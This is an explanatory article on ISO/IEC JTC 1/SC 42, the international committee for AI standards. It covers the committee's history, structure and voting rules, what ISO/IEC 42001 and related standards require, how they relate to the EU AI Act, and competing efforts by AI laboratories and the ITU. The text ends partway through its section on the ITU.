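# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and its claim to be the international home of AI standards

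## How SC 42 was set up and how it is organised

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence for two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies agreed to create it in October 2017, and it first met in April 2018. By September 2025 it had 40 publications, on subjects from basic vocabulary to the auditing of companies that use AI. *The new frontier for artificial intelligence*, an early ISO article, called it "the only body looking at the entire AI ecosystem". Other organisations also write AI standards, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The strength of SC 42's claim to be the international home of this work depends a good deal on who belongs to it and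 what its parent organisations allow it to cover.

### Standards, national bodies and liaisons

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to name, measure, build or manage something, such as the layout of a barcode or the steps a company takes to keep its data secure. Standards have no legal force unless a law refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract.

ISO works across most fields of industry and services, and IEC works on electrical and electronic technology. Each has one member per country, a national standards organisation rather than a government. These organisations range from private associations, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), to state agencies, such as China's. ISO calls its members "member bodies" and IEC calls its members "national committees", but their common rulebook uses "national body" for both (ISO/IEC, 2026). The rulebook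 is new; until 5 October 2026, ISO, IEC and their joint committee each had a separate supplement to the shared rules (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

The joint committee is JTC 1, which the two organisations run together for information technology. It divides its field among subcommittees: SC 27 deals with security, SC 38 with cloud computing, SC 42 with AI. Each national body decides, committee by committee, how far to commit itself:

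- A P-member (for "participating") must vote on every question formally put to the committee and contribute to its meetings. If it misses a required ballot, or skips two meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work, it gets a reminder. Without a satisfactory answer in four weeks it becomes an observer.
- An O-member (for "observing") receives the documents, may comment on them and may attend.

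A national body can also stay out of a committee altogether and still vote on the late drafts of its standards.

Outside organisations take part as liaisons, which may read and comment on drafts but cannot vote. Category A liaisons work with the whole committee, while Category C liaisons join individual working groups. In June 2026 ISO listed 26 organisations in Category A for SC 42, including the ITU, the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. It listed three more in Category C, including the European Parliament. Over 70 other ISO and IEC committees, on subjects from nuclear instrumentation to lifts and escalators, also have access to SC 42's documents.

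Working groups of experts do the drafting. P-members and Category A liaisons appoint these experts, who formally act in a personal capacity, whereas Category C representatives speak for their organisations.

### From Vladivostok to Beijing

JTC 1 published AI vocabularies from 1995, long before it had a committee for AI. These covered expert systems, machine learning and neural networks, and JTC 1 later merged them into one general vocabulary of information technology. IEC (2017) circulated a proposal for a committee to its management board. The proposers argued that more products were using AI effectively, new organisations wanted to standardise parts of it, and regulators had begun to take an interest. They considered new standards "necessary for widespread acceptance and use of AI in global society". To the best of their knowledge, nobody else was developing anything that would overlap,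 though they based this on an initial survey by JTC 1's own group on emerging technology. On the same form they named the ITU's standards arm and the engineers' association IEEE as bodies to work with.

JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at its 32nd plenary, held in Vladivostok from 2 to 6 October 2017. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported afterwards that AI came up throughout the meeting. Resolution 12 passed unanimously with the votes of 18 national bodies, including those of China, India, Russia, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It gave the new committee's secretariat to the US national body and the chair to Wael William Diab, an electrical engineer who was a senior director at Huawei Technologies in the committee's first period. China offered to host the first meeting and was interested in a vice-chair's post. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2-6 October 2017, Vladivostok, Russia*,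 the delegates also moved JTC 1's existing big data programme into the new committee.

SC 42's scope is short and has not changed since it was written. It opens with the general words "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence" and then gives SC 42 two tasks. The first is to "serve as the focus and proponent for JTC 1's standardization program on Artificial Intelligence", and the second is to "provide guidance to JTC 1, IEC, and ISO committees developing Artificial Intelligence applications". The second task explains why JTC 1 called SC 42 a "systems integration entity". Besides writing its own standards, SC 42 helps to coordinate the work of committees that deal with AI in hospitals, factories or banks.

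ISO's Technical Management Board and IEC's Standardization Management Board, which oversee technical work in their organisations, had to ratify JTC 1's vote to create SC 42. Both took it up in November 2017, and IEC gave its board until 17 November to vote. The decision went through without difficulty at IEC but ran into a problem at ISO.

### The dispute over societal concerns

Resolution 12 had recommended four topics for the new committee: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. Before SC 42 first met, IEC's board approved the programme with all four topics, but ISO's board, in its Resolution 125/2017, left out societal concerns.

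That meeting took place in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the delegates conceded that "societal concerns" is a very broad term, which can cover matters both inside and outside JTC 1's field. They attached a paper explaining what they meant and asked ISO's board to lift the exclusion on that basis. The board agreed in Resolution 53/2018. IEC had approved the topic at the outset, so it had nothing to amend. Ratification was complete in May 2018. On 7 May the big data programme moved to SC 42, and JTC 1 closed the working group that had run it.

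In the early ISO article, the chair's examples place algorithmic bias, eavesdropping and the safety of robots working beside people within the committee's remit, and AI's effect on the labour force outside it. Diab (2019) sorted the issues in much the same way in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for an ITU workshop. Reliability, privacy and security were already ordinary subjects for standards, economic effects went well beyond information technology, and bias and industrial safety lay somewhere between. The issues within the remit are those for which an engineer can specify a test or a design measure, so the committee's idea of social concern is narrower than most readers would expect from the phrase.

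The committee kept working on societal concerns after the dispute but never gave them their own working group. In October 2018 it decided to handle them "for now" through projects in its groups on trustworthiness and on use cases. In April 2019 it approved work on an overview of ethical and societal concerns, and four years later it agreed to hold a ballot on a project for guidance on addressing them.

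### Working groups and joint groups

After its first plenary, in Beijing, SC 42 had one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups to look into what else needed a standard. At the second plenary, in Sunnyvale in October 2018, the members set up working groups on big data, on trustworthiness and on use cases. They added a fifth, on computational approaches, in Dublin in April 2019. A year later the big data group widened its scope to all data for AI and analytics.

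The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), which covers the year to September 2025, lists six active joint working groups in addition to these five groups. In a joint group, experts from SC 42 and another committee draft documents together.

| Group | Subject | Partner committee |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | none |
| WG 2 | Data | none |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | none |
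| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | none |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches and characteristics of AI systems | none |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI-based systems | JTC 1/SC 7, software and systems engineering |
| JWG 3 | AI in health informatics | ISO/TC 215, health informatics |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | IEC/SC 65A, system aspects of industrial control |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | ISO/TC 37, language and terminology |
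| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment schemes | ISO/CASCO, conformity assessment |
| JWG 7 | AI in financial systems | ISO/TC 68, financial services |

JWG 1 worked with SC 40, the subcommittee for IT governance, on what boards of directors should know about AI. SC 42 closed the group in April 2022, after its standard was published.

Functional safety concerns whether the parts of a machine or plant that prevent accidents, such as an automatic shutdown, work when needed. Conformity assessment means checking a product or an organisation against a standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show that SC 42 backed the joint group on conformity assessment at Versailles in October 2024. The group on finance is about the same age.

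SC 42 carries out the second half of its scope through the joint groups. It cannot make a committee on medical software or banking adopt its ideas, so it shares the drafting with them. The functional safety group planned to go further and put its main specification to a joint ballot of SC 42, the IEC committee and JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards in support of the EU AI Act. Joint work takes longer, since every partner brings its own experts and procedure. SC 42 also does not lead all work that involves AI. At its first plenary of 2026, in São Paulo, JTC 1 gave responsibility for resource-efficient software to SC 39, the subcommittee for sustainability and data centres, with SC 42 in a supporting role.

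ANSI still holds the secretariat of SC 42 and supplies its committee manager, Heather Benko. The secretariat circulates drafts, prepares meetings and nominates the chair. Diab is still chair, and his term runs to the end of 2027. By then he will have led the committee for about ten years, counting from Vladivostok. The 2026 rules limit a person to nine years in total as chair of one committee, but they took effect after ISO had listed his current term. They also require the chair and the secretariat to set aside any national position.

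### Members and output

In January 2019 SC 42 had 22 P-members and 11 O-members. Of the 18 national bodies that had voted for the committee in Vladivostok, Norway and Singapore had joined as O-members and South Africa was not a member of either kind. By December 2020 ISO counted 31 P-members and 16 O-members, with six standards published and 22 under development. By September 2025 the committee had 49 P-members and 26 O-members, about a third of them from developing countries. It also had more than 800 experts, 40 publications and 61 active projects, 17 of them added within the year. By then South Africa had supplied one of the two convenors of the group on language processing.

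The membership totals overstate active involvement in SC 42. The committee holds two plenary meetings a year, and its business plan gives attendance as around 250 people, half of them online. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts at the October 2025 meeting in Australia. The next plenary, the seventeenth, was held in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026 and was the first in Southeast Asia. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (Enterprise Singapore, 2026) gives the hosts' forecast of over 250 experts and more than 35 national bodies. If that forecast was roughly right, only about half of the 75 member countries sent anyone, in person or online.

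SC 42's 40 publications also differ in weight. An International Standard is the full product of the process. A technical specification covers a subject that is still settling or on which members are not yet ready to agree a full standard, and a technical report only provides information. Of the eight documents that SC 42 added in the year to September 2025, four were International Standards, two were technical specifications and two were technical reports. Even among the four standards, one offers guidance on assessing the effects of an AI system, which users can follow as far as they choose, while another sets requirements for the firms that certify AI management, and an auditor can hold those firms to them.

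## What the main standards require and what they leave out

Five of SC 42's publications matter most to a company that builds or uses AI, but only two of them contain requirements that an outsider can audit.

| Standard | Published | Content | Can anyone fail an audit against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022 | Vocabulary and concepts | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risk | No |
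| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes, the company |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Guidance on assessing effects on people | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | July 2025 | Requirements for bodies that certify companies to 42001 | Yes, the certification body |

To see how the standards fit together, suppose a recruitment firm scores job applicants with a model it trained on its clients' past hiring decisions, and its recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications.

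### The vocabulary: ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have defined. The definition doesn't specify a technique, so both hand-written expert rules and neural networks can qualify. The firm's model also qualifies, because each score is a recommendation to a recruiter.

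Some of the other definitions differ from everyday usage:

- An *AI agent* is an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve "its goals". The definition leaves open who chose those goals, although an AI system's objectives must come from humans.
- *Autonomy* belongs only to a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A car that drives itself to an address its passenger chose is automated, but on this definition it is not autonomous.
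- *General AI*, or AGI, covers "a broad range of tasks" with "a satisfactory level of performance". A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. A general-purpose chatbot arguably meets the main definition already.

Later standards build on the terms in 22989. It is the only normative reference in 42001, meaning the only outside document whose content counts as part of 42001's requirements. SC 42's specification on explainability also takes its stages of an AI system's life from 22989. Without a shared vocabulary, a company and its auditor could disagree about whether a piece of software is an AI system.

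ISO/IEC 22989 also describes the roles of the organisations and people involved with a system. The recruitment firm is an AI producer because it developed the model. If it had bought the model, it would be an AI customer. The applicants are AI subjects. Under ISO/IEC 42001 a company has to work out its roles, and these can determine which requirements and controls apply to it.

### Advice on risk: ISO/IEC 23894

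ISO 31000 is ISO's general standard on risk, for any organisation and any kind of risk. 23894 keeps its process and adds advice on AI at each step. The recruitment firm would work through it roughly like this:

1. **Consult.** The firm talks to recruiters, clients and people who can speak for applicants.
2. **Set the scope, context and criteria.** It decides which jobs the model may screen for, which employment laws apply and how much risk it will accept.
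3. **Identify risks.** It looks for sources of risk that ordinary software may lack. Past hiring decisions, for example, may have favoured men, and a model trained on them can repeat the pattern.
4. **Analyse them.** It estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. 23894 separates consequences for the organisation from those for individuals and for society, so a rejected applicant's loss counts even if it costs the firm nothing.
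5. **Evaluate them.** It compares the results with the criteria from step 2.
6. **Treat them.** It might retrain the model, have a recruiter read a sample of low-scoring applications, or stop using the model for some jobs.
7. **Monitor, review and record.** It repeats the checks, since the mix of applicants can change after the model goes into use.

The scope statement for ISO/IEC 23894, as listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, presents the standard as guidance that any organisation can adapt to its circumstances. A firm that skips step 4 therefore ignores good advice without breaking any requirement of the standard.

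### The management system: ISO/IEC 42001

42001 makes much of this process compulsory for any organisation that wants to conform. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without deviations. The clauses follow a structure common to ISO's management system standards, including those on quality and information security, so a company can extend a system it already runs. The obligations are in clauses 4 to 10:

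- **Clause 4, context:** identify the company's roles, the relevant laws and the people with a stake in its AI, and decide which activities the system covers.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** adopt an AI policy and give named roles responsibility for it.
- **Clause 6, planning:** assess and treat risks, assess effects on people, and set objectives.
- **Clause 7, support:** provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents.
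- **Clause 8, operation:** carry out the plans and monitor whether the controls work.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** run internal audits and management reviews.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** correct failures and keep improving the system.

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. The company must set criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the text gives no thresholds. The company must then choose controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, and compare them with a reference list in Annex A. Mohandas, in a guide for the security association WiCyS, counts 38 controls there under nine objectives. The list covers areas such as policy, resources, data, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers.

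A company can leave out some of the 38 controls and add its own, but it must write a *statement of applicability* that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The recruitment firm might include controls on the origin of its training data and leave out one on outside suppliers because it built the model itself. The designated managers must then approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

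Clause 6 separately requires an *impact assessment*, which covers how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. For the recruitment firm, misuse could include a client treating the score as a measure of honesty. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on when to make the assessment, how to document it and how to use it in risk management. The firm must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. It need not publish the result, and it decides which interested parties may see it, so rejected applicants may never learn that the assessment exists.

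### What an auditor checks

To be certified, a company hires an outside body to audit it. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, then check whether its management system works as documented. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits usually once a year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on the competence and consistency of auditors of AI management systems. It appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the bodies that issued the earliest certificates worked without it.

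At the recruitment firm, an auditor would look for evidence such as:

- a scope statement that includes the scoring model
- risk criteria, and a risk assessment that uses them
- an impact assessment that deals with applicants
- a reason for each control from Annex A that the firm left out
- records showing that recruiters carried out the promised checks
- internal audits, and corrections where those audits found faults

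None of this is an independent test of the model. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 40 men and 26 women score high enough for a recruiter to read their applications. The women's rate is 13%, which is 65% of the men's rate of 20%. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long suspected discrimination when that ratio is below 80%. A firm that has also set its own criterion at 80% must treat the result as an unacceptable risk and act to reduce it, but a firm that has set it at 60% can accept the same result.

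ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an acceptable figure. An auditor could still object that the firm had ignored employment law, because 42001 requires the firm's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A US firm would struggle to defend 60%, but the objection would rest on US law and the firm's own commitments. SC 42 has published separate documents on measuring bias in AI-aided decisions, treating bias in classification models and measuring those models' performance. These would help the firm run a good test, but 42001 does not require their use.

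A certificate means only that auditors found, on the evidence they examined, that the firm had a working system for managing AI within a stated scope. It does not cover the model's error rate, its effect on women or whether it picks good employees. Buyers also need to know the scope, because a company can certify one division and leave out the rest.

The gap may narrow. SC 42 says that certifiers can also build 42006 into schemes for AI products and services, and that its joint group on conformity assessment is working on a framework for such schemes. A product certificate could address the model directly, but people would first have to agree on what the model had to achieve.

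### Uptake, and why Europe wrote its own standard

National bodies have widely adopted these standards. ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) has identical national editions in Japan, India, Brazil and Australia, among others. Europe adopted it unchanged in June 2023. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to give the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), national status and withdraw any conflicting standard by the end of that year. Europe has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 too, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of the European text.

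National adoption puts a standard in a country's catalogue, but it is weak evidence that companies follow it. Certificates are better evidence. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four named services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 alongside the US government's NIST framework as a benchmark for the risk programmes of companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring. The state later postponed the law.

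The EU AI Act treats most software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, and its Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. JTC 21, the European committee, drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, even though 42001 looks like an obvious candidate. It put the draft out for public comment in October 2025.

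Meeting ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with the EU AI Act, mainly because the two define risk differently. In 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, and a company looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A recruitment firm could therefore meet 42001 with risk criteria that fall short of European law. The Act also attaches duties to each high-risk system, while 42001 applies to the organisation.

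The Act and 22989 also use "autonomy" differently. The Act describes AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy", while 22989 uses the phrase "varying levels of automation" and reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals. Anyone writing European standards based on 22989 has to distinguish the two meanings.

There is still a reasonable case for using 42001. A company that sells in many countries would rather run one system and pay for one audit. The standard is also compatible with the Act, because a note lets an organisation take its definition of risk from another source, such as ISO and IEC's guide on safety, and companies must take account of the laws that apply to them. But 42001 leaves the European definition of risk optional, and a regulator needs a text that makes it compulsory. JTC 21's decision was sound for that purpose, though it leaves companies with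 two overlapping systems to maintain.

SC 42 and the European committees still work together on many projects. The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements set out how the international and European bodies share work, and SC 42 listed the use of these agreements among its challenges for 2024. A year later it was still discussing the agreements with ISO, IEC and JTC 1.

### Development times and advanced AI

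SC 42 took about four years to produce 22989, from 2018 to July 2022, and 38 months to produce 42001, from project approval in October 2020 to publication in December 2023. The last formal step for 42001, a vote on the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023), took eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months after 22989. The standard's definition of an AI system already covered ChatGPT, since it included "content" among the outputs, but the standard lacked much of the vocabulary that people now needed. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft amendment, adds terms such as hallucination, prompt engineering and retrieval-augmented generation. Even after approval, these additions will not automatically become part of 42001, because it cites the 2022 edition of 22989 by date and under its rules only the cited edition applies.

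The committee's plans show a similar lag. The projects it added in the year to September 2025 include guidance on generative AI applications and work on the risks of generative AI and the reporting of AI incidents. Its data group planned to take up data management for AI agents within 12 months. The group on computational approaches put a "potential AGI related topic" under "5 years+", which means 2030 or later. The testing group set the same timeframe for a specification for models that keep learning during use, although the introduction to 42001 already warns that such systems need special consideration.

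SC 42 relies on horizontal standards, which apply across sectors and do not depend on a particular model. It describes terminology, management systems and frameworks as a platform for others to build on. The reasoning is that a general standard can outlast the models in use when experts wrote it, and this holds up well for 42001. Its requirements to set risk criteria, assess effects on people and correct failures make as much sense for an AI agent in 2026 as for a scoring model in 2020.

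It works less well for vocabulary, as the amendment shows, and does not help with tests. A company about to release a very capable model needs to know which dangerous abilities to look for, how to measure them and what result should stop the release. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to have a process for answering such questions, but the answers have to come from somewhere else.

### The laboratories' own standards body

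Three leading AI companies have decided to look for those answers themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body to test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) that it could also slow the industry if necessary. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

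Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Without that oversight, the group lacks an important part of the original model, because FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

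According to Stan, the new body's rules would cover pre-release tests of models, reports of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. SC 42 already has a project on incident reporting, and its 42006 standard covers auditors, though of management systems rather than of models. The companies would add most in testing for the dangers of the most advanced models.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's fuller account of the plan, describes disagreement in September over whether the body should run tests itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work. The organisers had not settled the membership rules. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but these developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

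Aidan Gomez, head of the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post that The Straits Times quoted, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was about who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". By early December 2026 the three companies had not announced a launch.

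## The committee's case: national votes, consensus and work with the ITU

Gomez's question to the American laboratories, about who drafts the rules and who has a say, is one that SC 42 can answer better than they can. National bodies vote on its standards, and no company has a vote of its own. SC 42's chair and ANSI, which runs its secretariat, have made the case for the committee in slides, interviews and business plans. They make five main claims:

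- **One country, one vote.** Diab used the phrase in slides for the European standards body ETSI in February 2024.
- **Consensus among many kinds of expert.** In ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), Diab said that academics, regulators, ethicists and people with legal backgrounds had joined the technologists at the table for ISO/IEC 22989.
- **An "ecosystem approach".** SC 42 gathers business, policy and ethical needs and turns them into technical requirements.
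- **Links to sector committees.** ISO and IEC already have committees for hospitals, factories and banks, which can build on SC 42's work.
- **Voluntary standards that help trade.** Diab told ANSI that international standards reduce fragmentation, and with it the cost of building AI systems and checking that they meet requirements.

These claims do not extend to authority over all AI standards. SC 42's scope makes it the focus of JTC 1's programme, and ANSI calls it the focal point for AI "within ISO/IEC JTC 1". Neither the scope nor the business plan gives it power over the ITU or IEEE. The boldest claims are about the breadth of its work. ANSI described SC 42 as the first international committee of its kind to look at the full AI ecosystem, and the early ISO article called it the only one.

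### How a draft becomes a standard

The 2026 rules from ISO/IEC set out the route for an International Standard:

1. **Proposal.** A national body, another committee or a Category A liaison can propose a project and nominate its leader. P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. In a committee of SC 42's size, the project needs two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five of those in favour must name experts to work on it.
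2. **Working draft.** A working group writes the text until its experts reach consensus.
3. **Committee draft.** P-members and O-members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies in ISO and IEC have 12 weeks to vote.
5. **Final draft.** National bodies vote again, over six weeks, on a text that is closed to technical changes. A draft that passed its enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.
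6. **Publication.** The central offices correct any remaining errors and publish within six weeks.

The rules now cancel a project automatically if it takes more than 36 months to reach the final draft, although a committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. This single limit replaces several alternative timetables (ISO, 2026). ISO/IEC 22989, which took about four years, would probably have needed the extension.

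An enquiry draft or final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from outside the committee, are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against a draft if the national body gives no technical comments.

Suppose 40 P-members vote and nobody else does. If 29 are in favour and 11 against, the draft passes the two-thirds test with 72.5% but fails overall, because 27.5% of the votes are negative. It would pass at 30 to 10. When only P-members vote, the working threshold is therefore three-quarters. Votes from other national bodies can change the result, as can the rule on comments:

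| P-member votes counted | Other votes | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 for, 11 against | None | 72.5% | 27.5% | Fails |
| 30 for, 10 against | None | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| 29 for, 9 against (two more gave no technical comments) | None | 76.3% | 23.7% | Passes |
| 29 for, 11 against | 4 for | 72.5% | 25% | Passes |
| 26 for, 14 against | 20 for | 65% | 23.3% | Fails |

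Votes from four countries that never joined SC 42 could thus get a draft approved, but not if it failed the two-thirds test among P-members. If all 49 of SC 42's P-members as of September 2025 voted, and nobody else did, it would take 13 votes against to block a standard. The United States and China together would need 11 allies. The claim of equality holds up well on this point.

### Who decides that there is consensus

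Most of the bargaining over a text happens before the formal votes, when the committee works by consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous.

The chair judges whether the committee has reached consensus, in consultation with the committee manager. They must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but they may record an unresolved objection and proceed. Americans hold both posts in SC 42. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position, but still has a good deal of discretion in judging consensus.

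If the secretariat wants to move a draft forward and two P-members disagree, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. When consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of P-members can decide whether the draft goes to enquiry. A national body can also appeal. These checks help countries that follow the work closely. A country that first reads a text at the enquiry stage can vote against it, but by then others have settled its structure and most of its wording.

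Diab told ANSI that 35 countries voted on the enquiry draft of 22989, which sets out the basic vocabulary of AI, and offered this as a sign of wide interest. ISO has 170 members, and although some lack full voting rights, most of the countries that could have voted did not.

### Offices and project leaders

The 2025 business plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists 19 offices, including the chair, the committee manager and the convenors who run the working groups. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland have one each.

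About a third of SC 42's member countries are developing countries, a figure its leaders often mention. These countries have an equal vote, but they hold only two of the 19 offices that run the work, counting China as one of them. The South African convenor represents ISO's language committee in a joint group, so China's is the only office that SC 42 itself has filled from a developing country.

Ireland's four offices, held by three people, suggest that economic size matters less than having a national body that can find willing experts. Countries whose standards bodies have few staff and no travel budget would probably still struggle to do this. The new rules may help them slightly. Committees must now invite candidates before reappointing a convenor, and ISO encourages secretariats to consider chairs from other countries. SC 42 will have an early chance to act on this when Diab's term ends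 in 2027.

China has put forward a different measure of influence. According to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the country's market regulator announced in November that China had led 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and coordinated work on 49 more for particular sectors. The English report does not mention ISO or IEC, so some of the 78 may belong to the ITU or other organisations. SC 42 had 101 publications and active projects in September 2025. Even if half of the 29 were in SC 42, China would be far more prominent in the committee's projects than among its officeholders.

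Leading a project gives a country advantages. Whoever proposes a project chooses the subject, nominates the leader and is expected to supply a first draft or at least an outline. The leader calls meetings and normally runs the discussions. Other countries have to argue for changes to an existing text, which is usually harder than writing the first version.

Leading a project does not give a country control of the result. Project leaders, like chairs, must set aside national positions, and they report to the convenor of the working group. Widening a project's scope takes a two-thirds vote. The country that led the work has one vote on the final draft, the same as a country that sent nobody. A count of China-led projects is therefore a better measure of China's influence on the agenda than of its power to get standards approved.

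### From ethical needs to technical requirements

SC 42's ecosystem approach starts with needs from outside engineering, such as legal requirements, public concerns and what a hospital or bank has to do. The committee looks for requirements that several sectors share and covers them in its horizontal standards.

Committees share much of this information through use cases, which are short descriptions of AI at work. SC 42's 2024 collection has more than 185, written on a template that the committee adapted to include ethical questions. Diab calls use cases the "currency" between standards committees. For example, a health committee can describe a system for reading scans, and SC 42 can then work out which of the system's needs also arise in banking.

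A law may forbid discrimination in hiring without explaining what a programmer should do about it. SC 42's specification on unwanted bias supplies techniques for use throughout a system's life but, like ISO/IEC 42001, does not set the acceptable gap between men and women. SC 42 provides methods for addressing ethical concerns and leaves the hardest value judgements to others. That limit is sensible for a committee of standards bodies, but the phrase "technical requirements" can suggest that SC 42 settles those judgements too.

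SC 42's links to sector committees are a more distinctive strength. Through its joint groups, it already works with specialists in medical software, industrial safety and banking, and a new standards body would need years to build those relationships. On projects shared between ISO committees, only the lead committee's P-members used to count towards approval, and SC 42 leads most of its joint groups. ISO has now decided to count the P-members of all the committees involved, with one vote per country. Where the partner is an IEC committee, as in functional safety, each organisation holds its own ballot.

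The trade argument rests partly on World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Under these rules, a government that bases its technical rules on international standards is less likely to face a complaint that it is obstructing imports. Trade is therefore a good reason to prefer international standards to national ones. WTO members have agreed six principles for deciding whether a standard is international, including openness, consensus and attention to developing countries, and ISO and IEC designed their procedures to meet them. Trade is a weaker reason to prefer SC 42's standards in particular, because the principles describe a process without naming an organisation, and the ITU can meet them too.

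### The ITU as a partner

The ITU, a UN agency, has been in liaison with SC 42 since October 2019 and is now in Category A, as is the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers. The ITU has no vote, but SC 42 must treat its comments like those of a national body, and the experts it appoints can lead projects or convene working groups. It can also propose new standards, a right that the OECD has already used.

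Outside the committee, the three organisations deal with each other as equals. In July 2025 they joined IEEE and other partners in launching a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. The database responds to a call in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact for standards bodies to work together on AI. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) records the launch, at which Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, was the most critical speaker. Gill said that the usual development cycle was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs" and that the number of standards often confused governments and companies. The database makes overlaps between standards easier to find but does not remove them.

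In December 2025 the three held a summit in Seoul. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries; ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) later put attendance at about 270 from 49. In the Seoul Statement, issued on the first day, ISO, IEC and the ITU committed themselves to:

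1. take account of how AI interacts with people, organisations and society when they develop standards
2. deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
3. strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and use AI standards
4. improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on training and skills.

The statement sets no deadlines and does not divide the work. Its first two commitments matter most for SC 42, which had to argue in 2018 for permission to deal with societal concerns. By 2025, its parent organisations, ISO and IEC, had jointly committed to addressing those concerns with the ITU, a UN agency.

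### The ITU's own case, and what Doha decided

The ITU has 194 member states, a UN mandate and a long record of helping poorer countries build networks. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong to it, and most of its standards are free to read. Its strongest argument against relying on ISO and IEC alone is that governments represent themselves in the ITU, whereas in ISO and IEC they depend on national standards bodies, which may be private or have few people who know about AI.

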